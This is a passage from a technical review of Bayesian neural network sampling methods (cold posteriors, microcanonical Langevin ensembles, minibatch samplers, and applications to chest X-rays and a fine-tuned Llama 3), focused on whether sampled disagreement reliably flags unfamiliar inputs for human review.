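The ordinary posterior has $T=1$, and a cold posterior has $T<1$. Unlike changing the parameter $\lambda$ in AdamMCMC, lowering $T$ sharpens the prior as well as the likelihood. For a Gaussian posterior, cooling to $T=0.1$ multiplies every standard deviation by 0.32. The ratio of the spread on unfamiliar inputs to the spread on familiar inputs stays the same, but a fixed threshold will flag fewer inputs.

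In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues argued that Bayesian neural networks need a cold posterior to predict well, and that at $T=1$ they do worse than a single trained network. The HMC runs contradicted this, since they beat deep ensembles at $T=1$. Izmailov and colleagues then reran Wenzel and colleagues' own sampler on CIFAR-10 and traced the effect to data augmentation:

| Setting | Accuracy at $T=1$ | Accuracy at $T=0.1$ |
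|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization, augmentation | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response normalization, augmentation | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch normalization, no augmentation | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response normalization, no augmentation | 84.3% | 80.8% |

The HMC study uses filter response normalization in place of batch normalization. Whichever normalization the network used, cooling helped with data augmentation and hurt without it. One plausible reason is that augmented copies act like additional data, which should narrow the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues also point out that unadjusted samplers tend to give too wide a distribution at large step sizes. A temperature tuned with such a sampler may partly compensate for the sampler's bias, so it shouldn't carry over to MALA unchanged.

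The effect also occurs beyond augmented images. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures clearly improved Bayesian agents learning to play small video games, and describes cooling as deliberately underestimating uncertainty. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) takes a more favourable view. It shows that a cold posterior is also an ordinary posterior under a different prior and likelihood, and that cooling helps when the original posterior underfits the data. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) proposes choosing the temperature from the data, usually during warm-up, without sampling at a grid of temperatures.

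These arguments concern prediction quality, not the spread on unfamiliar inputs. Cooling doesn't reliably fix the weakness on corrupted images. On MNIST digits with added noise, HMC at $T=0.001$ closed the gap to ordinary training. But in the covariate-shift experiments, $T=0.01$ improved results on some kinds of noise and worsened them on other corruptions, and the average over all corruptions barely changed.

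### Whether the spread shrinks in larger networks

The ResNet-20 is tiny by current standards. If the spread changes with network size, a threshold that works on a small network may fail on a large one. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained sets of ten networks on MNIST at increasing widths. Accuracy stayed about the same, but the spread among the ten networks' predictions, measured by mutual information, fell on both digits and unfamiliar images of clothing and house numbers. A fixed threshold would therefore have missed more unfamiliar images as the networks grew. The AUROC for separating digits from clothing still improved slightly, because the spread on digits fell too. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath found a marked loss of detection performance in similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

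Kirsch suggests that a wide network averages over many internal sub-networks. Averages of many networks differ less from one another than single networks do. When Kirsch divided 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups and compared the groups' averaged predictions, disagreement on images of house numbers fell as the groups got larger. Kirsch also cut ten different sub-networks out of one wide MNIST network and recovered most of the missing mutual information. Kirsch acknowledges that this fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

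Separately trained networks could also disagree less as they widen even where the exact posterior doesn't narrow. In the infinite-width limit that Henning and colleagues studied, the posterior generally keeps a positive variance away from the training data.

How disagreement changes with network size can depend on the method used to estimate it. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared ResNets with 11.7 to 60.2 million weights on CIFAR-10. Disagreement rose with size under a variational method called IVON but showed little dependence on size under Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units at test time. In vision transformers, another type of image network, disagreement under dropout fell slowly as the networks grew.

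For language models, the trend is more consistent. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measures the spread by how much combining several models lowers their average loss. Across seven families of models, the spread fell as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of weights and $\gamma$ lies between 0.08 and 0.20. A model ten times larger therefore has 17% to 37% less spread. The spread was higher on specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas, but it also fell with size there.

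Larger models also make fewer errors, so some decline in disagreement is appropriate. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split a model's avoidable error into a part that disagreement reveals and a part that all the models share. Even a perfect posterior sampler would miss the shared part. That part fell faster, by roughly 32% to 53% for each tenfold increase in model size, so disagreement accounts for a growing fraction of the avoidable error. The exact fraction depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is.

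Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the effect of a common starting point. Their small language models shared the first part of training, then continued separately on the remaining data in different orders. Models that separated halfway through training lost about 63% of the spread of fully independent models. Extrapolating the fitted curve gives a loss of about 82% for models that separate with 10% of training left. Continued training is not posterior sampling, so these percentages don't transfer to MALA. But short chains from one trained network share its entire training history, and at the step sizes HMC needed, they would move far too little to make up for it.

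## Many short chains started from separately trained networks

Short chains started from one trained network all depend on how that network was trained. The common remedy is to train several networks from different random starts, run one chain from each, and pool the samples. *Connecting the Dots* proposed this design in 2024 under the name Bayesian deep ensemble, and much of the recent work on sampling neural networks uses some version of it. Training finds the different solutions, so each chain only has to explore around one.

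### Spread within chains and between them

Suppose there are $K$ chains of equal length. On some input, the networks from chain $k$ give predictions with mean $m_k$ and variance $W_k$, and the mean over all the chains is $m$. By the law of total variance, the pooled predictions have variance

$$\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K W_k}_{\text{within chains}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K (m_k-m)^2}_{\text{between chains}} .$$

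Mutual information splits in the same way, into the average mutual information within each chain plus the mutual information among the chains' averaged predictions.

The between-chain part can make up for chains that have hardly moved, but training determines much of its size. In the two-feature regression example, the second weight never receives a training gradient, so it keeps its random initial value unless weight decay shrinks it. AdamW multiplies the weight by a constant slightly below 1 at each step, so its final size depends on how long training lasts.

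The table shows the effect of pooling many 1,000-step chains, ignoring rejections, when the second weight varies by different amounts across the trained networks. The correct standard deviation is 1.

| Standard deviation across trained networks | Variance within chains | Variance between chains | Pooled standard deviation | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.092 | 0.33 | 2.6 |
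| 1 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.84 | 1.96 | 15 |

Every row has the same posterior, and the chains move almost the same small distance. The pooled spread is right only when the starting weights vary as much as the prior. R-hat doesn't identify that row, and it is lowest in the row with the smallest spread. Under a common initialization rule, the weights into a unit with 16 inputs have a standard deviation of 0.25. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, pooled short chains would give too small a spread in such directions.

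Adding chains doesn't correct this error, because it comes from how often training finds each kind of solution. Suppose the posterior gives 90% of its probability to networks that predict 0 on some input and 10% to networks that predict 1, so the correct variance is 0.09. If training finds both kinds equally often and no chain crosses from one to the other, the pooled variance approaches 0.25 as the user adds chains. If training instead finds the rarer kind only once in a hundred runs, all ten chains in a set of ten will predict 0 about 90% of the time, which gives a pooled variance of 0.

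### Microcanonical Langevin sampling

The main example of the design is Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles (MILE), by Sommer and colleagues. The sampler keeps track of the weights $\theta$ and a direction of travel $u$, a vector of length 1. With $d$ weights and posterior $\pi$, they follow

$$d\theta=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\Big(\frac{\nabla\log\pi(\theta)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dW\Big).$$

The chain moves at constant speed. The gradient turns it uphill, the random noise $dW$ disturbs its direction $u$, and the factor $I-uu^\top$ keeps $u$ at length 1. The constant $\eta$ controls how quickly the chain loses its earlier direction, whereas MALA keeps no direction from one step to the next.

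When nearby chains move towards higher posterior density, the gradient turns them in the same direction, which packs their states closer together. The factor $1/(d-1)$ makes this crowding match the rise in density, so exact motion leaves the posterior unchanged for any $\eta$.

A computer has to simulate the motion in finite steps, each of which uses two gradients over the full training set. Exact motion conserves a quantity called energy, so any change in energy measures the numerical error. MILE has no acceptance test to correct this error, but during warm-up it adjusts the step size to keep the variance of the energy error, divided by the number of weights, near a target that falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

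Each chain has 50,000 warm-up steps. The first 40,000 set the step size, and the rest estimate how far the chain should travel before it loses its direction. Training ends near a peak, and the long warm-up gives the chain time to leave it. The chain then takes 10,000 sampling steps, and the user keeps every tenth or hundredth network.

Most experiments used 12 chains of 120,000 full-data gradients each. These chains are short compared with those of the HMC reference run, which used 20 million gradients per chain, but they would still take far too much computation for a large network. In the main benchmark they took minutes because the networks had only a few hundred weights.

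### Results against NUTS and deep ensembles

Sommer and colleagues compared MILE with chains that use the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a self-tuning form of HMC that leaves the posterior unchanged. NUTS usually needed about nine times as many gradients as MILE. Both kinds of chain started from the members of a deep ensemble, which was also the baseline. The table gives LPPD on six regression datasets and the sampling time in minutes, excluding training.

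| Dataset | Deep ensemble | NUTS chains | MILE | Time, NUTS | Time, MILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.024 | 0.558 | 0.612 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Bike rentals | 0.390 | 0.625 | 0.645 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Concrete strength | −0.072 | 0.301 | 0.336 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Building energy | 1.227 | 2.072 | 2.300 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Protein structure | −1.024 | −0.760 | −0.750 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.623 | 2.674 | 2.859 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

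Both samplers clearly beat the deep ensemble. MILE's lead over NUTS is small relative to the standard errors on most datasets and is clear only on the energy data. The NUTS chains had just 100 warm-up draws, so they aren't a reference for the exact posterior. A much longer warm-up improved MILE slightly on the bike data, which suggests 50,000 steps didn't remove all the initialization error.

In a comparison with a rival particle-based method, MILE had the better log-likelihood on five of seven small classification datasets but was overconfident on Sonar, a two-class dataset with 207 examples. Its average negative log probability there was 0.979, against 0.536 for the rival and 0.693 for always predicting 50%. MILE still classified 78% of the test cases correctly, so some of its mistakes must have been very confident, and a referral system based on uncertainty would have trouble catching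 those.

The next table separates the benefit of sampling from the benefit of having several networks. The first three rows come from MILE, and the last from the minibatch version described below. All values are LPPD.

| Task (number of weights) | One trained network | One chain | Deep ensemble | Ensemble of chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere radar data (850) | −0.404 | −0.168 | −0.309 | −0.167 |
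| MNIST digits (7,452) | −0.299 | −0.209 | −0.179 | −0.129 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing (61,706) | −0.361 | −0.225 | −0.227 | −0.216 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (11.2 million) | −0.439 | −0.355 | −0.303 | −0.260 |

On the radar data, one chain gives almost all of the gain. On CIFAR-10, eight trained networks without sampling beat one chain, which suggests that differences between the starting networks matter more there. These results cover only four tasks and two samplers, so they aren't good evidence of a trend with network size.

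Sampling adds something that training more networks doesn't. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026), a single MILE chain scored −0.154 on the radar data, while a deep ensemble of 8,000 networks scored −0.292. On the airfoil data, 10 chains scored 0.766, while 125 trained networks, which took about the same computation, scored 0.029. Some of this gain may come from moving away from the posterior's peak to more typical networks, rather than from a wider spread.

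### A minibatch version for larger networks

MILE computes its gradients on the full dataset, which rules it out for large networks. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) used minibatch gradients instead and removed the added noise, because minibatch gradients are already noisy. They prove that in the small-step limit the resulting sampler preserves the posterior if the minibatch noise is equally strong in every direction, but not if its strength varies by direction, as it usually does.

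They measured the resulting bias on a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths, adding artificial noise to the gradient. After a million steps, the reported bias corresponds to a typical error in the estimated variances of about 8% when the noise was uniform and about 100% when it was uneven and correlated. Their remedy is a diagonal preconditioner that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its noise. It is meant to even out the noise, whereas the optimizer-derived mass matrices are meant to even out the widths of the posterior. The preconditioner reduced the error to about 33%, compared with about 61% for SGLD. The noise in this test was deliberately strong, so the figures don't apply directly to neural networks.

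The preconditioned sampler, pSMILE, also needs protection from numerical instability. It fits a distribution to recent energy errors and cancels any step whose error exceeds the 98th percentile. In a test of the version without the preconditioner, removing this safeguard reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 10%, which is chance level.

The larger tests used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million weights on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs. The ResNet had eight chains, each with 15,000 minibatch steps (roughly 150 passes over the data), and sampling took about 10% longer than training. The transformer had four chains. Cyclical SGLD is SGLD with a step size that repeatedly jumps up and then shrinks.

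| Method | ResNet-18, LPPD | ResNet-18, accuracy | Transformer, LPPD | Transformer, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | −0.986 | 76.9% |
| Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% | −0.782 | 76.4% |
| SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | −0.784 | 75.8% |
| pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.4% | −0.771 | 77.3% |

Sampling improved LPPD in both networks, but pSMILE and cyclical SGLD were practically tied on the ResNet. On the transformer, pSMILE's lead depended on its initial step size. pSMILE's LPPD was −0.893 with a step size of 0.10, −0.771 with 0.15 and −1.059 with 0.20. The scores at 0.10 and 0.15 should have been nearly the same if the chains had reached equilibrium and the discretization error were negligible, so at least one of these conditions seems to have failed.

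Directions that the training data don't constrain are a particular problem for this sampler. The minibatch gradient has no noise there, so a weight attached to an always-black pixel gets no random push. Apart from any initial momentum, only the prior's pull towards zero moves it. The preconditioner would have to divide by an estimated noise of zero, the same difficulty as with the AdamW mass matrices. Sommer and colleagues didn't test unfamiliar images, and the AUROC of 0.995 they report for the ResNet measures how well it separates the ordinary classes.

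### Whether to keep the acceptance test

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that strict acceptance tests are not the way to make sampling work in large networks. These tests force the step size to shrink as the network grows, and they expect the starting point and the limited number of samples to cause larger errors than the finite step size.

A calculation for MALA supports this argument. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian with variance 1 in each of 11.2 million directions, and $h=0.1$. Without the accept-reject test, the sampler settles at a standard deviation only 1.3% too large in every direction. With the test, it would accept fewer than one proposal in $10^{38}$, even at equilibrium. Reaching the optimal acceptance rate requires an $h$ about eight times smaller, and starting the chain at the peak requires one about 170 times smaller. The 1.3% error is far smaller than the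 shortfall in the first row of the regression table, where the spread was 0.22 instead of 1.

However, the calculation assumes equal widths and constant curvature. In a real network, a step size that suits one region may be far too large in another. With MALA, the user would see the acceptance rate fall, but an unadjusted sampler has no acceptance rate to check. Extreme errors are still obvious. When Sommer and colleagues ran the original microcanonical sampler from trained networks without their modifications, 78% to 86% of the chains ended in invalid numbers. But a moderate bias could go unnoticed, because the sampled networks would still predict well.

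MILE's energy target partly replaces the missing signal by limiting the average error per weight. The pSMILE guardrail is a weaker substitute because its threshold is a percentile of recent errors. If all the errors grow, the threshold grows too, and the sampler still cancels about 2% of its steps. A more informative check is to repeat the run with half the step size and more steps and see whether the spread on the inputs of interest changes.

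Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence for large Bayesian networks with a realistic budget. They defend sampling as an approximate method that predicts better than the alternatives. They also argue that precise control of the step error matters less because each chain stays in a local region anyway. This is a reasonable point about the acceptance test, but it also means that any wider variation in the pooled samples has to come from the separate training runs.

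Keeping the test wouldn't solve this problem. A chain that will stop long before equilibrium is too short to benefit from MALA's long-run guarantee, so dropping the test to move faster can be sensible.

### Ten thousand chains

Kobialka and colleagues tested how much adding more chains helps. They ran 10,000 MILE chains on the airfoil data with 1,000 samples from each, 8,000 chains on the radar data and 1,000 on the bike data. They also ran 1,000 SGHMC chains on a small image classifier for Fashion-MNIST. LPPD rose only slowly after about the first 10 to 20 chains. They take this early slowdown as a sign that an approximate posterior is practical to obtain.

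LPPD would level off in this way even if the chains sampled the wrong distribution. Suppose each chain gives the correct answer to a test question an average probability that varies from chain to chain, with a standard deviation equal to $c$ times its mean. Averaging $K$ independent chains then leaves the expected log probability about

$$\frac{c^2}{2K}$$

below its limit. The gap halves with each doubling of $K$, so most of the gain comes early. The limit itself depends on where training puts the chains and how far they move. Reaching it shows that there are enough chains of this kind, but not that they represent the posterior.

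The theory in the same paper gives a reason to worry about unfamiliar inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the training predictions with respect to the weights. To first order, moving the weights along a direction $v$ with $Jv=0$ changes no training prediction. Kobialka and colleagues show that, in a local Gaussian approximation with prior variance $\tau^2$, the posterior variance along every such direction is also $\tau^2$. For a new input, let $j_*$ be the vector of derivatives of its prediction, and let $P$ project onto these directions. They then contribute

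$$\tau^2\,\lVert P j_*\rVert^2$$

to the variance of the new prediction. This is the regression example in general form. Larger networks have more such directions, and whether they matter depends on the new input.

LPPD on ordinary test data can't show whether the chains have covered them. In the regression example, every ordinary test input has a second feature of 0, so the second weight doesn't affect LPPD. Even if 1% of the test inputs had a second feature of 1, replacing the correct spread of 1 with 0.22 would lower the expected LPPD by only about 0.0013, which is less than the standard errors in the MILE regression benchmark (0.004 to 0.216). Sommer and colleagues caution that a high LPPD doesn't imply a faithful posterior.

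Each prediction also requires one pass through the network per sample, so ten chains of 1,000 samples each require 10,000 passes. Sommer and Rügamer regard this as the main practical bottleneck once sampling works, and they want methods that compress the samples afterwards. They note that an average prediction needs fewer samples than an accurate estimate of a rare outcome, so a compressed set that preserves LPPD could still lose the few networks whose predictions differ on an unusual case.

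### Predictions from unconverged chains

Papamarkou and colleagues defend the use of chains that haven't converged. They consider it implausible to obtain the exact posterior over the weights, but possible to obtain an accurate predictive distribution. They report that it can be hard to get chains to converge in a fixed time even for a network with fewer than a hundred weights.

The symmetry between hidden units is the best reason to accept their argument. A network with two hidden layers of 16 units has $(16!)^2$, or about $4\times10^{26}$, equivalent arrangements of its units. No set of chains could visit them all, but that isn't necessary because they all compute the same function.

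The defence doesn't apply when a chain misses networks that compute different functions from the ones it found. Two networks can agree on all the training data and disagree on a new input. A chain that finds only one of them will be accurate on inputs similar to the training data but overconfident on the new one. The predictive accuracy that Papamarkou and colleagues cite is consistent with both this failure and the harmless one.

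Convergence diagnostics also handle this distinction poorly. *Connecting the Dots* recommends assessing mixing within each chain separately from agreement between chains. According to Sommer and Rügamer, even diagnostics on the predictions can mislead, because they can give better scores to chains that are alike. In the regression table, for example, the least varied set of chains has the lowest R-hat.

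Sommer and colleagues measure mixing inside a chain by cutting it into four consecutive pieces and computing R-hat as if the pieces were separate chains. For the unfamiliar prediction in the regression example, R-hat is about 2.2 whether the chain has 1,000 or 2,000 steps, because the chain is still almost a pure random walk over such short runs. The calculation uses only one chain, so the starting points of the other chains can't mask the poor mixing.

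MILE improved on NUTS by this measure, but all its values stayed well above 1.1. These values were computed on the weights, so some of the slow mixing may be harmless movement between equivalent networks. Both MILE studies found the most separated groups of solutions in the first and last layers, while chains moved more freely in the middle layers. The first layer contains the weights that multiply any input feature that was constant in training. A user who needs warnings about such inputs should therefore compute the four-piece R-hat on the networks' predictions for unfamiliar examples, and report the within-chain and between-chain variances separately.

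## Chest X-rays and a fine-tuned language model

Two studies have applied short chains to tasks close to safety applications. One sampled networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the other sampled part of a large language model and tested whether the model could recognize unfamiliar text. Both samplers omit MALA's acceptance test, so the results show how short chains perform in practice but not how MALA would perform.

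### A forward-and-backward sweep over the data

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, use a Langevin method with momentum. The weights $\theta$ have a velocity $v$, and with $f=-\log\pi$ they follow

$$d\theta=v\,dt,\qquad dv=-\nabla f(\theta)\,dt-\gamma v\,dt+\sqrt{2\gamma}\,dW,$$

where $\gamma$ is the friction and $dW$ is random noise. In each step, the chain drifts for half a step with friction and noise, the gradient changes the velocity, and the chain drifts for another half step. Each part has an exact solution, so with the full gradient the only error comes from alternating between them.

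To avoid computing the full gradient, the sampler divides the training set at random into $N$ minibatches. It takes one step with each minibatch, then goes through them again in reverse order. Each minibatch's gradient differs from the full gradient, but these errors sum to zero over a complete pass if the weights have hardly moved. The error that remains depends on the order of the minibatches, and the reverse pass cancels its leading part.

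Paulin and colleagues prove that after $k$ steps of size $h$, the distribution $\pi_k$ of the chain's weights satisfies

$$W_2(\pi_k,\pi)\ \le\ A\,e^{-rh\lfloor k/N\rfloor}+C\,h^2\sqrt d .$$

$W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The first term is the initialization error, and the second is the lasting bias. An error of order $h^2$ in each of $d$ weights adds up to a distance of order $h^2\sqrt d$. Halving the step size therefore divides the bound on the bias by four. With independently drawn minibatches, the bias is typically of order $h$, so halving the step size only halves it.

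The proof assumes that each minibatch's share of $f$ is strongly convex, which isn't true of a neural network. In a test on a one-dimensional Gaussian, the bias fell as $h^2$, as predicted. But a simpler scheme that also uses every minibatch once per pass, without reversing the order, did about as well, so most of the benefit may come from covering the whole dataset evenly.

Paulin and colleagues also measured how much an acceptance test reduces the usable step size, using logistic regression on Fashion-MNIST. They combined the same sweep with a form of HMC that includes the test, which needed a step size of 0.00001 to accept 84% of its proposals. Its predictions were about as well calibrated as those of the unadjusted sampler at a step size 100 times larger, 0.001. This posterior has a single peak, so the factor of 100 may not hold for neural networks.

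### What the X-ray chains sampled

The study used four image classifiers:

| Task | Weights | Training images | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 870,882 | 5,217 | 64 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 1,265,258 | 60,000 | 64 |
| Blonde or brown hair (Celeb-A) | 1,612,306 | 55,400 | 64 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 73,038,346 | 50,000 | 4 |

For the three smaller networks, each run began with 15 epochs of ordinary training from random weights. Five more epochs produced a running average of the weights, which became the chain's starting point. The chain then ran for 40 epochs, the first 10 of which were burn-in. Sampling therefore took about twice as much computation as training.

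The chains did not target the ordinary posterior. Paulin and colleagues multiplied it by a Gaussian centred on the starting weights, with variance 1/50 for the X-ray network. This keeps the chain in a region where the loss is smooth enough for fairly large steps, but it also limits the spread. In a direction that the data don't constrain, the prior has variance 1, and the variance of the new target is

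$$\frac{1}{1+50}\approx0.0196 .$$

The standard deviation is 0.14 instead of 1. At the X-ray settings, the burn-in lasts about four relaxation times in such a direction. The chain therefore has time to cover the narrower target distribution, and running it longer would not widen the spread. In the two-feature regression example, each chain would give a spread of 0.14 on an unfamiliar input, well below the alarm threshold of 0.5. The rest of the spread needed to reach the threshold would have to come from differences between the trained networks.

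Data augmentation narrows the X-ray posterior further. Random rotations, shifts, crops and brightness changes expanded the 5,217 images to 47,400, and each counts as a separate observation in the likelihood. With about nine times as many observations, the standard deviation in well-constrained directions falls to roughly a third.

Paulin and colleagues checked mixing by starting four chains near each of 16 trained networks and computing R-hat for the average training loss. The values were close to 1, which is reasonable evidence that the chains mix within the narrowed target. However, the training loss doesn't change along directions that the data don't constrain, so this check can't show whether the chains mix along them.

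### Calibration on familiar images

On all three smaller tasks, the sampled ensembles were slightly more accurate than ensembles of the same number of trained networks, and clearly better calibrated. Paulin and colleagues plot these results, including those for the X-rays, as curves without printing the values. They do give figures for the wide CIFAR-10 network, averaged over four runs:

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average negative log probability |
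|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Adam) | 87.3% | 0.015 | 0.548 |
| Averaged weights | 89.4% | 0.014 | 0.562 |
| One sampled chain | 89.8% | 0.005 | 0.309 |

The chain cut the calibration error by more than half. The comparison favours the chain somewhat, because its prediction averages many networks while each of the other results comes from a single network. The CIFAR-10 experiment did not include a deep ensemble.

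Sommer and Rügamer take the study as evidence that adding chains makes the results less sensitive to errors in each local approximation. This is plausible, but it concerns the quality of predictions on ordinary test images.

On Fashion-MNIST, two versions of SGHMC that targeted the full posterior did worse than the samplers confined to a narrow region. The samplers also differ in how they simulate the motion, so the narrow target may not explain the difference. Even so, the result shows that good calibration on familiar images doesn't require a chain to cover the full posterior.

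All the X-ray results come from 600 test images in the same collection as the training images. Paulin and colleagues did not test patients or hospitals unlike those in the training data, and they did not report how much the sampled networks disagreed. The study therefore supports using short chains to improve predicted probabilities for patients similar to those in the training data, but it doesn't show that a doctor could use disagreement among the networks to recognize a patient who is different.

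### Ten chains in one layer of Llama 3

Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024) report a direct test on unfamiliar inputs in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, which introduces a software library for Bayesian deep learning. They took Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion weights, sampled the 218 million weights they had made trainable in its last attention layer, and kept the rest fixed.

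The training data came from science textbooks. Duffield and colleagues ran ten SGHMC chains in parallel for 20 epochs, which took about 16 hours on one A100 processor. Their parallel method normally keeps only the last state of each chain, so it closely resembles a deep ensemble trained with added noise.

For the test, they generated 100 factual statements about science with ChatGPT, checked them by hand and removed the last word of each, which the model had to predict. The unfamiliar inputs were the same statements translated into Samoan. They scored each input by either the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures total uncertainty, or the mutual information, which measures disagreement among the networks. The English loss in the table is the average negative log probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.

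| Model | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, mutual information | English loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without fine-tuning | 0.62 | | 4.68 |
| One ordinary fine-tune | 0.80 | | 4.20 |
| One SGHMC chain | 0.85 | 0.17 | 4.28 |
| Ten SGHMC chains | 0.90 | 0.95 | 4.40 |

The headline improvement is from 0.80 to 0.95. The baseline is a single network fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent and scored by entropy, because mutual information measures disagreement between networks and is always zero for a single one. Two thirds of the improvement remains when both methods use entropy, and the rest comes from switching to mutual information.

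The experiment has no comparison with an ensemble of ten ordinary fine-tunes, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the sampler's noise and how much from having ten networks. Duffield and colleagues point out that the added noise becomes very small with large datasets, which makes ordinary deep ensembles close to their method. An ordinary ensemble might therefore have done nearly as well.

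A single short chain can give a misleading measure of uncertainty. Its AUROC of 0.17 means that the sampled networks disagreed more about the English statement than about the Samoan one in 83% of pairs, so a system using this score would have escalated the wrong texts. Duffield and colleagues suggest that the chain stayed near one peak, so the networks it collected were too similar. The entropy score from the same chain worked much better, so the failure was specific to the disagreement within the chain.

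The ten chains had a slightly worse English loss than the ordinary fine-tune, 4.40 against 4.20. They gave the correct token about 18% less probability, in the geometric mean. The ordinary fine-tune's loss had a standard deviation of 0.14 over four random seeds, so the difference could partly be chance.

Samoan is also an easy case, because simple software can identify the language of a text without a Bayesian model. A harder and more relevant test would use fluent English questions on subjects that the model doesn't know. Sommer and Rügamer think it is still unclear whether this kind of uncertainty helps with open-ended text. They see a better case for it when a language model acts as a classifier, for example in triage.

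### What is lost when most weights stay fixed

Duffield and colleagues sampled less than 3% of Llama 3's weights. To see what this leaves out, split the weights into a sampled part $\theta_A$ and a fixed part $\theta_B$. Under the full posterior, the variance of a prediction $f$ is

$$\operatorname{Var}(f)=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid\theta_B)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb E[f\mid\theta_B]\big).$$

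Fixing $\theta_B$ removes the second term and evaluates the first at only one value of $\theta_B$. In the regression example, a user who samples the first weight and fixes the second gets an unfamiliar spread of exactly 0, however many steps the chain runs. A short chain in both weights gives 0.31, and a longer one would eventually reach 1.

In a deep network, the fixed layers turn each input into features, and the sampled layers receive only those features. If an unfamiliar input produces the same features as a familiar one, every sampled network will give both the same prediction, so the spread of predictions can't distinguish them, however accurately the chain samples the remaining weights.

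Choosing the sampled weights carefully can limit the loss. In *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025) fit a variational approximation to the whole network and use it to estimate how much each weight contributes to the variance of the predictions. They then run HMC on the most influential weights and fix the rest at their average values. They found that a large proportion of the weights contribute little to predictive uncertainty. But a ranking based on familiar inputs could leave out weights that matter for unfamiliar ones, such as the second weight in the regression example, which has no influence on predictions for familiar inputs.

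Sampling only part of a network can still be worthwhile. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) found that a Gaussian approximation for only the last layer reduced overconfidence, while rescaling the outputs of an ordinary network left it overconfident. Sommer and Rügamer also recommend sampling part of the network as a practical option for very large models.

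### From AUROC to an alarm threshold

The AUROC of 0.95 measures how well the score ranks pairs of texts. A system that escalates cases to a human has to compare each score with a threshold, and its user needs to know what share of unfamiliar cases the system misses at that threshold and what share of familiar cases it escalates.

Suppose the exact posterior gives these spreads for 1,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar inputs:

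| Spread | Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 250 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 40 |

The system escalates every input with a spread above 0.25. It misses 10 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and escalates 50 of the 1,000 familiar ones. Now suppose a chain gives half the correct spread on some or all of the inputs:

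| Spreads | Threshold | AUROC | Unfamiliar missed | Familiar escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.25 | 0.97 | 10% | 5% |
| All halved | 0.25 | 0.97 | 60% | 0% |
| All halved | 0.125 | 0.97 | 10% | 5% |
| Only unfamiliar halved | 0.25 | 0.88 | 60% | 5% |

Halving every spread keeps the inputs in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. But the system now misses six times as many unfamiliar inputs. It also stops escalating familiar ones, which a user could mistake for an improvement.

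The number of human reviews also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which the AUROC doesn't reflect. If 100 inputs in 100,000 are unfamiliar, the correct spreads lead to 90 useful escalations and about 5,000 unnecessary ones. A reviewer who sees one unfamiliar case in 57 may stop paying close attention.

Tests of real detectors show how much an AUROC can leave out. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN, which appeared earlier in the comparison with HMC, and SNGP, a network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process. Both detectors were trained on CIFAR-10, and neither uses sampled chains. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images each detector missed when its threshold was set to escalate 5% of familiar images and when the threshold was instead tuned on CIFAR-100 photographs.

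| Detector | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed, 5% threshold | Missed, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN | LSUN scenes | 0.979 | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN | SVHN house numbers | 0.899 | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | Tiny ImageNet | 0.974 | 14.1% | 3.2% |
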